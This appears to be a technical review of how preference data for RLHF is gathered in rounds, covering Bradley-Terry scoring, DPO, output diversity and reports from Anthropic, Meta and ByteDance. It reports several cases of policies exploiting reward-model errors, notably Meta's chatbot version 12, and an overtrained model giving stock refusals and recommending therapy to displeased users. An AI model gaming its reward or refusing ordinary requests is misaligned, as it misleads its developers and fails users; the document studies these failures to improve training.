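# Collecting preference data in rounds: keeping sampled responses diverse and gathering feedback efficiently

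## How preference data is collected in rounds

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator prefers. Each of these judgments is called a comparison. Developers of language models use the data late in training to teach qualities, such as helpfulness or tact, that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare responses rather than grade them because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow*, people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, not necessarily good, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

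A developer can gather all the comparisons before training starts or gather them in rounds. In each round, the current model writes responses, annotators compare them, and the developer uses the comparisons to update the model. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round.

### One round, step by step

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The numbers in the following outline of a round come from the set-up in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026).

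1. The developer draws a batch of prompts from a large stock, here 64 at a time.
2. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, here sixteen. These form the candidate set. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each token partly by chance, so repeated runs can give different responses. A setting called temperature makes the picks more or less random. Asghari and colleagues limit each pick to the five likeliest tokens.
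3. The developer chooses one pair from each candidate set. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. The choice can be random, or it can favour the pair whose label promises to be most informative, which is active selection.
4. An annotator labels the pair. In this set-up a large model that had learned from real human choices plays the annotator; such a stand-in is a simulated annotator. Outside experiments, developers also train on comparisons that a model makes in place of people, known as AI labels.
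5. The new comparisons go into an update of the reward model, a second model that gives any response a score meant to predict preference.
6. The policy trains to write responses that score higher, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

### From comparisons to scores

Steps 5 and 6 need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

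$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

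The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all responses to a prompt can be placed on a single scale. This is a fairly strong assumption, because it rules out a population that on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the model as a tool for matching players in games and find it unclear why it should suit responses, most of which are compared with very few others. Dong and colleagues accept that the model may miss some of the complexity of human preference but keep it as a useful approximation.

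To fit the reward model, the developer stores each comparison as a triple: the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$ (for winner and loser). The reward model's loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such triples is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and training minimizes the loss. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the total before averaging if the reward model gave the eventual winner an 88% chance, but 2.13 if it gave the winner only a 12% chance, so confident mistakes change the scores most.

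The policy could now simply chase the highest score, but the scores are estimates, and they are least reliable for text unlike anything annotators have compared. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The KL-penalised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

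The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The right-hand term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

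Mathematicians can solve this objective exactly. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. An extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

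With several rounds, the developer also has to choose the reference model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original starting model throughout. They liken a variant that resets the reference to the previous round's policy to maximising the reward with no penalty. In that variant, each round penalises only the change made in that round, and these changes can add up to any distance from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues use a moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference, which lags behind the current policy.

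Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges steps 5 and 6. Their derivation starts from the formula for $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the policy's implicit score for a response. For the policy under training $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, that score is

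$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

or $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes the response than the reference model does. Putting $s_\theta$ into the reward model's loss in place of $r$, and again averaging over the stored triples, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

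This method doesn't use a separate reward model. The two models are identical at the start, so every implicit score is zero and the predicted probability for every pair is 50%. Each training step then makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$, with a larger update when the implicit scores rank the pair wrongly.

### Whose responses, and how often to update

A comparison is on-policy if the current policy generated both responses, and off-policy if an older or different model did. In reinforcement learning, on-policy strictly means generated by the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

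The source of the compared responses matters because a reward model learns only from the kinds of response in its training comparisons. Suppose the starting model rambles, and the reward model learns from comparisons of its responses that shorter is better. Once the policy becomes concise, the reward model has to distinguish correct concise answers from incorrect ones. The old comparisons provide little information about that, yet training continues to push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Dong and colleagues describe the general problem that a finite dataset cannot cover the whole space of prompts and responses, and a policy does poorly when training takes it outside what the data covers. Labels on the policy's latest responses correct the reward model's scores where the policy is exploiting them.

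Off-policy data has the advantage that it already exists. Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets rather than generate responses and pay for new labels.

How closely the labels follow the policy depends on the schedule. Asghari and colleagues set three side by side.

Under the offline schedule, the starting model writes all the responses. The developer collects all the labels, fits the reward model once and then trains the policy, so annotators can't judge the responses the policy produces during training. The original form of DPO is also offline.

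The periodic schedule collects a large set of labels before each retraining. In Asghari and colleagues' version, a period is 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons. At the end of each period, they train a new reward model and a new policy from the initial parameters, using all the comparisons so far. The new policy then generates the responses for the next period. With 200,000 training prompts, they train about eight times. With shorter periods, the responses come from a more recent policy, but the additional trainings make the computation burdensome. The schedule suits human labeling because, according to Lambert, vendors deliver labels in weekly batches.

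The online schedule updates both models slightly after every 64 comparisons, without ever retraining them from scratch. The same 200,000 prompts then give 3,125 updates, and each response comes from a policy at most one small update behind the current one. Usage of "online" varies. Dong and colleagues use "online iterative" for any training that collects new feedback from annotators between updates, even in a few large batches.

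### Why similar responses waste labels

Fresh responses are of little use if they are all the same. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that quotes a remark about water intake (roughly 20% of it comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers) and asks whether the sentiment is negative or positive. An annotator comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." can only judge the wording, so the choice will be close to random. Comparing "positive" with "Neutral." requires the annotator to decide whether the remark is positive.

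If 51% of annotators would pick one wording over another, telling that apart from 50% with a margin of two standard errors would take about 10,000 labels, and hardly anyone needs to know about a difference that small.

The waste can be measured more exactly if the developer has a specific question. Suppose annotators either want such remarks called positive or want them called neutral, the two possibilities start out equally likely, and the answer they want scores two points higher. Suppose also that the wording pair is very weakly related to this question. The information in one label is then as follows, measured in bits (one bit settles an either/or question with equally likely answers). The percentages are invented for illustration.

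| Pair | First response wins, if annotators want "positive" | First response wins, if annotators want "neutral" | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" / "Neutral." | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| "Positive." / "Positive sentiment." | 51% | 49% | 0.0003 bits |
| "positive" / a garbled string | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |

By this measure, one label on the pair that differs in substance is worth about 1,600 labels on the pair that differs in wording. Comparing a response with the garbled string is useless for the opposite reason, since everyone can predict the winner.

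A pair with a 50% forecast can still be worth labeling. Before any label arrives, the developer's best forecast is 50% both for "positive" against "Neutral." and for the two wordings. In the first case, the developer doesn't yet know which response labelers prefer, and a label can help settle that. In the second, labelers have no preference, so the forecast will stay at 50% however many labels are collected. When selecting pairs actively, Asghari and colleagues therefore look for disagreement among many versions of the reward model instead of forecasts near 50%.

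Pairs of near-duplicate responses also contribute little during training. A DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, so the two effects cancel exactly on any opening tokens the responses share. With "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", the update affects only whether the model stops after the first word.

### Where the two difficulties arise

Loss of output diversity harms preference data collection at the point where the policy generates the candidate responses. Diversity is lost as the responses to a prompt differ less and less in wording, meaning or the values they express. Training tends to narrow the policy's responses in this way, and Li, Oh and Li (2025) observe in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the standard procedure relies solely on the policy's inherent randomness. For example, suppose a prompt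 has two substantively different answers. If the policy gives the more common one 70% of the time, two random responses differ in substance in 42% of cases. This falls to 9.5% if the policy gives the more common answer 95% of the time, and to 2% if it does so 99% of the time.

Sampling more candidate responses per prompt helps up to a point. With sixteen responses, a policy that gives the common answer 95% of the time still produces no example of the other answer for 44% of such prompts. If it gives the common answer 99% of the time, that share rises to 85%. Any method for choosing a pair can only choose from responses the policy wrote. In this field, exploration means sampling responses beyond those the current policy would favour, in order to learn about preferences.

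Labelling is slow and expensive, and the steps on either side of it have to wait. Lambert estimates that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. If a careful comparison takes five minutes, a period of 25,600 comparisons takes about 2,130 hours of work, or roughly a week for 53 full-time annotators. On the online schedule, 64 annotators could finish a batch in five minutes, but each batch has to wait for the update from the previous one. Running 3,125 batches in sequence would take nearly eleven days of round-the-clock labelling, even if the updates took no time. Large batches avoid most of this waiting, but the policy then trains for longer between batches of labels, on scores for responses that nobody has compared.

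## Reports from companies that ran the rounds with human annotators

Because human labels are expensive, most evidence on rounds with human annotators comes from companies that were building a product at the time. These companies had to keep responses diverse and gather feedback efficiently at full scale, but they seldom ran controlled experiments because teams preparing a release usually change several things at once.

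### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected comparisons from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models about any text-based task. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

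The helpfulness data came from three sources. The starting model wrote the responses for the first 44,000 comparisons. For the next 52,000, the same model usually wrote sixteen responses and a reward model trained on the first set picked the best, a procedure called rejection sampling. Crowdworkers pointed out that this made the model slower to reply, and Anthropic raised their pay. The last 22,000 comparisons used policies trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, Bai and colleagues mixed the new comparisons with the old and trained a new reward model and policy. They call this online training, but it is closer to what Asghari and colleagues call the periodic schedule.

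An earlier experiment had convinced Bai and colleagues that they needed fresh comparisons. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave it higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses, and they could collect more by using responses from the improved policy.

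But reinforcement learning also lowers the policy's entropy, the randomness of its output, and Bai and colleagues worried that this would limit the diversity of the data. They had seen an extreme case earlier in the project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. They traced this to overtraining on harmlessness. Crowdworkers collecting the harmlessness data had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and a stock refusal was enough to score well.

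To increase diversity in the weekly rounds, they deployed several policies at once, taken from different points in training and from different weeks. They say only that this "perhaps" improved diversity, and they did not compare rounds with and without it.

The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of test comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues read the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if every pair had the same gap in score, the best possible accuracy would be 74% for a gap of 1.05 points and 67% for a gap of 0.71. Even a perfect reward model would therefore show the same decline if the gap shrank by about a third of a point.

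Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained on the weekly data. Those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test with identical training settings. One run used the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and the other used a dataset of the same size with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers still clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

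This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful for training than the same number of comparisons of the starting model's responses, but it doesn't show that the weekly updates were necessary. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs one early reward model and no retraining of the policy. The prompts also differed, because each run drew them largely from its own comparisons. The pool of crowdworkers changed over the project too, and Bai and colleagues think it probably improved, so the later labels may have been more careful.

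### Pairs too close to call

In 2023 Meta ran similar rounds for its chat model Llama 2, with nearly nine times as many comparisons. It collected 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta took on more annotators and they became quicker at the work. At five minutes a comparison, the last batch would have taken about 520 people working full time for a week.

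Annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was. Over the weeks, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" grew sharply and the share rated "significantly better" shrank. Meta attributed this to its models improving, so that annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and each did much worse on the close pairs in its own test set.

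| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness reward model correct | Safety reward model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

For pairs at the bottom of the scale, the reward models were only slightly more accurate than chance, and annotators agreed with one another less often.

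Two responses can get a close rating because they give the same answer, as with "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", or because they are different but similarly good, as with two good poems on different subjects. Meta's figures do not separate these cases, so we can't tell from them how much of the trend came from the policy producing similar responses. Meta also asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, which may have shifted the ratings.

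Meta first used the ratings to train the reward model to leave a wider gap in score where the preference was stronger. This raised average accuracy on helpfulness only from 62.5% to 63.0%. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta dropped the idea and trained only on comparisons with one of the top two of the four ratings for preference strength. Bai and colleagues had also discarded the weakest preferences. Discarding close pairs is reasonable, but each usable comparison costs more as the model improves, because more of the pairs are close.

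Meta did not disclose how many Llama 3 comparisons it collected or discarded, only the share for each subject, such as 82% for general English. Neither Meta nor Anthropic published the price of a label. Even basic rules can be hard to establish from the outside. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, had to infer Anthropic's filter from a remark about preference strength. It concluded that Anthropic kept only pairs in which one response was considerably better, which is stricter than the rule Bai and colleagues state.

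### Keeping the responses varied

For each Llama 2 comparison, Meta sampled the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature. At temperature 1, a model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. At 1.3, if only two tokens are possible, one with a 5% chance rises to about 9%.

Meta found that the best sampling temperature changes with training. It generated up to 100 responses per prompt at various temperatures and recorded the highest score from its reward model. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature for sampling 10 to 100 responses was between 1.2 and 1.3, so a team that keeps its original temperature will miss some of the best responses the policy can write. Meta did not test whether annotators' labels are more useful for training when the responses are sampled at these higher temperatures.

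Raising the temperature also increases variety more for some prompts than for others. Meta sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts and measured how much their wording overlapped. Responses to creative prompts still became more varied as the temperature rose, much as they had before reinforcement learning. With factual prompts, later versions increasingly gave the same answer even at high temperatures. Questions with one correct answer, such as a country's capital, don't need varied responses. A single fixed answer would matter more on prompts where people's values differ, but Meta did not report results for those.

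Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 on the responses from version 2 that the reward model scored highest, and used no older samples. People at Meta who read the output noticed that version 3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing rhyming lines. From then on, Meta added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. It reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures. Rejection sampling from only the latest policy can preserve only what that policy still writes and the reward model still scores highly, so an ability that weakens in one round is less likely to return in the next.

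With Llama 3, Meta relied more on mixing models. After each of six rounds, it gave annotators several models with different strengths, trained on different data mixtures, and sampled the two responses to each prompt from two different models. For comparisons about images, it updated the pool of models every week. Separately trained models can give different answers to a prompt even when each would give the same answer sixteen times. The drawback is that many of the responses come from a model other than the one that will train on them. To deal with its data becoming outdated, Meta trained the reward model on all its comparisons but used mainly the latest batches for DPO.

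Llama 3 annotators could also improve their preferred response, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. Meta then ranked the edited response above the preferred one, and the preferred one above the rejected one. Editing adds text that the policy might never have sampled. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), about a ByteDance model that works with images, annotators pick the response that needs the least correction and improve it. One reason the report gives is that editing partly makes up for the lack of diversity among a few samples. Meta made editing optional for image prompts because the time spent on more edits meant fewer comparisons.

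These precautions are sensible, but neither Anthropic nor Meta ran a round without them for comparison, so their reports cannot show how much any one precaution improved the labels.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The most detailed record of repeated rounds is *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), who developed the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more between August 2024 and spring 2025. Those eight releases came 19 to 41 days apart, and 31 days apart on average.

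Each cycle begins with conversations between users and the current model. There are too many to label, and popular characters and common topics would dominate a random sample. After filtering for privacy and safety, Nie and colleagues use a small model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar lists. They group the conversations into clusters and remove near-duplicates. They limit each character to 3% of the sample and require at least 10% to be opening turns, because first impressions matter to users. They also balance the sample by language, region, conversation length and what the user was trying to do.

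To give annotators an alternative response, they either sample one from a pool of models or have a model rewrite a response following instructions that experts wrote. They filter out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model cannot learn to rely on these differences. Annotators then choose the more engaging response. Some judge logged conversations, while others chat with a character themselves and judge its responses turn by turn.

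The comparisons are used to train a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The next policy also starts from Llama 3.1. It first learns from the highest-scoring responses to recent user prompts, then gets a small amount of DPO training for urgent fixes to safety and style, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. To choose prompts for reinforcement learning, the team at first looked for low average scores, but this picked four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations get low scores regardless of response quality. The team then switched to prompts on which the scores of several responses vary widely. This favours prompts where the policy still produces both good and bad answers over those where it gives similar answers each time.

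Most of these measures keep the prompts varied. Nie and colleagues do not report how much the responses to a single prompt differ, so their fifteen versions provide little evidence about whether the policy's responses became less varied. Their closest figure is the share of responses that match a template, which fell from 10.3% in version 4 to 7.9% in version 5, the last version for which they report it. They also found that the model overused certain phrases ("OMG" appeared in about 4% of responses), and they cut such repetition by 60% in live traffic by cleaning up the training text.

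### What the engagement figures measure

After each release, or a promising change in training, the team compared the new model with the old one for seven days on randomly assigned users. Two measures of engagement decided the result:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of days in the test on which user $i$ engaged with the characters, $S_i$ is that user's total activity, such as messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged at all and 0 otherwise. Breadth rises when people come back on more days, and depth is the average activity of users who engaged. Depth can fall even if nobody uses the product less. For example, if 100 people send 50 messages each and a better model attracts 20 more who send 10 each, depth drops by 13%.

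Neither measure shows whether users are better off. People may write more because a character is good company, because it flatters them, or because it keeps misunderstanding them. The human labels don't show this either, because annotators were also choosing the more engaging response.

| Version | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
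|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The win rate is how often the reward model scores the new version's response higher than the old version's. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements. Seven releases improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both.

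Random assignment makes these solid tests of each release as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of the preference data. Much of the progress in versions 9 and 10 might have happened without any new comparisons. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, that version's entire gain. In version 10 the characters began to offer pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's gain in breadth.

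### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four successive batches of comparisons to see how well old labels predict new ones. Each model had trained on all the batches up to its date. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model predicted correctly, first for logged conversations and then for the live chats. Guessing would give 50%.

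| Reward model's latest data | September 2024 batch | October 2024 batch | November 2024 batch | December 2024 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

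Within about a month, a reward model became much less accurate on new comparisons. The November model got 61.9% of the December batch right on logged conversations and 54.6% on live chats, when guessing would get about 50%. Adding the December comparisons to the training data raised these figures to 74.2% and 66.9%, and accuracy on the older batches held steady or improved slightly.

The drop can't be explained by the December responses being too similar in quality, because then no reward model could have reached 74% on them. Accuracy recovers fully after training on the new batches, whereas in Anthropic's data it stayed lower on the newest responses even after training on them. The new batches therefore differed in some way that a reward model could learn. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. They kept the annotation guidelines as constant as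 they could, but the policy, the users' conversations and the product all changed between batches, and the table doesn't show which change mattered.

Given the size of the jump, it is also important that no test comparisons were used in training, because any overlap would make the recovery look larger than it was. Nie and colleagues say they keep separate prompts for measuring win rates, but they do not describe the split for this table.

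They tested one of the possible causes by running reinforcement learning twice from the same model, once with prompts from the latest version's conversations and once with prompts from earlier versions. In a live comparison, the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. They report no margin of error for this test, but the margin on depth in the eight release tests was between 1 and 5 percentage points, so the gain in depth is unlikely to be chance.

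The policy wrote its own new responses in both runs, so the result supports using fresh prompts but doesn't show how much fresh comparisons help. A prompt here includes the conversation so far, with replies from whichever model was live at the time, and the policy tends to imitate those replies. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attributed to emojis in the earlier turns.

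Extra labels also helped fix a specific fault. Many users who wrote in Hindi got replies in English, and the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. The team collected more comparisons to correct this and added new training examples for the policy. On a set of difficult prompts, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Users' conversations had already exposed the problem, so the team didn't need a statistical method to choose which pairs to label.

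### Version 12

Version 12 looked like the best release so far when judged by the reward model. On prompts from user traffic, its responses scored higher than version 11's in 70.7% of comparisons. But users were no more likely to return, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had led the policy to produce responses on which the reward model was unreliable.

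The same problem had existed in milder form from the start. Before launch, annotators preferred each new version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. The rate according to the reward model was between 53.6% and 57.6%. Bai and colleagues had also found that crowdworkers' ratings of their weekly policies did not match the reward model's predictions.

The dates give little reason to blame an outdated reward model for version 12. The November batch is dated a week before version 12 came out, so the November reward model probably guided version 12's training. That reward model did better on the following month's comparisons than either of its predecessors had done on theirs.

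After this failure the team adopted a rule that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 followed the rule and engagement recovered. But they report a win rate of 68.1% for version 14, which is above the limit, and that version had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. Applied strictly, the rule would have blocked two of the three releases with the biggest gains in depth.

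The gap between the two win rates looks more informative. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release. Nie and colleagues also treat a large gap as a warning sign. But version 12 is the only clear failure, so any rule that singles it out will seem to work.

The episode also shows how slow rounds limit a team's ability to respond. Reward-model scores were available before release, but the team needed a live test to establish the drop in engagement, and the next version came out 41 days after version 12. In the meantime, the team could only change how it used the labels. It kept the models that predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank responses in rejection sampling.

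### Getting labels with less waiting

Other companies have tried to shorten the wait by collecting labels during ordinary work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that suggests replies to customer-support staff. While handling real cases, the staff choose between two responses, record whether they used a suggestion and why, check whether the articles it drew on were relevant, and report missing information. Retraining now takes weeks instead of months. In a pilot with US staff, the helpfulness of the suggestions rose by 8.4% and staff adopted them 4.5% more often.

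The people giving these labels know the job and need an answer anyway, which makes this an attractive way to avoid the labelling bottleneck. The pilot does not show what the comparisons contributed, because the updates used all four kinds of feedback together. The approach also depends on expert users, whereas someone chatting with a character on Instagram has no comparable duty to judge its replies carefully.

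For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance has its latest reward models rank the responses before annotators see them, which saves effort. But if annotators tend to accept the suggested order, the labels from each new round will repeat the reward models' mistakes instead of correcting them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers some evidence that giving annotators extra help can be worth the risk. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels improved a reward model's score by 0.4 points. With extra help, which at its fullest included search engines and leading language models, the improvement reached 3.2 points. The same annotators labelled three datasets, each with a different level of help, and the developers first checked that the datasets were similarly useful for training. The labels are still human judgments, though they may partly reflect a language model's output.

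### Rewards that do not come from annotators

Companies have also reduced their need for comparisons by using other rewards. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how early alignment methods relied mainly on human preferences, and how developers then turned to verifiable rewards for tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. It also describes more recent work in which researchers have begun to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a response.

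Some developers use no human annotators to build their training data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a set of 1.25 million prompts with reference responses, assembled this way for reinforcement learning. People still ranked responses to evaluate the reward model.

Human comparisons remain useful for tone and style, which no program can check. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, describes using them in the last phase of training. Cohere alternates between offline training on preference data and online reinforcement learning, and ranks responses with a reward model trained on human preferences. It found that alternating helped keep the model from losing other skills or exploiting the reward model. The data for this phase also includes comparisons specific to mathematics, coding and following instructions.

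*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house model with separate rewards for following instructions, calling software functions and general quality. When the developers trained on several of these at once, the model improved on the other rewards but followed strict instructions less closely. They eventually trained three specialist models and merged their parameters in two stages.

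No company says what share of its reward now comes from people, so it is hard to measure how far they have shifted away from human feedback. Varied responses still matter when a program can check the answer. If all sixteen responses to a problem are wrong in the same way, the checker gives them the same score and the policy has little to learn from.

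## Mathematical analyses of narrowing outputs and of exploration

Company reports describe policies that repeat themselves, but too much changes between releases to identify the cause. Mathematicians can instead study a simplified case in which they fully specify the objective, the penalty and the annotators. In that case, they can prove that narrow output is the correct solution to the standard training objective. It is harder to settle whether a narrowing policy will still find good responses by chance, and the theorems on this question seem to conflict.

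### Why the optimal policy is narrow

A short rearrangement proves that the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, $\pi^*$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Take the logarithm of $\pi^*$, solve for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$ and a single prompt, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

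The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and any other policy $\pi$ falls short of it by exactly $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this means when people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in score is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimal policy's odds are

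$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy gives the majority's answer more often than people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues report that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an answer that 80% of people prefer makes up 99.9999% of the policy's output.

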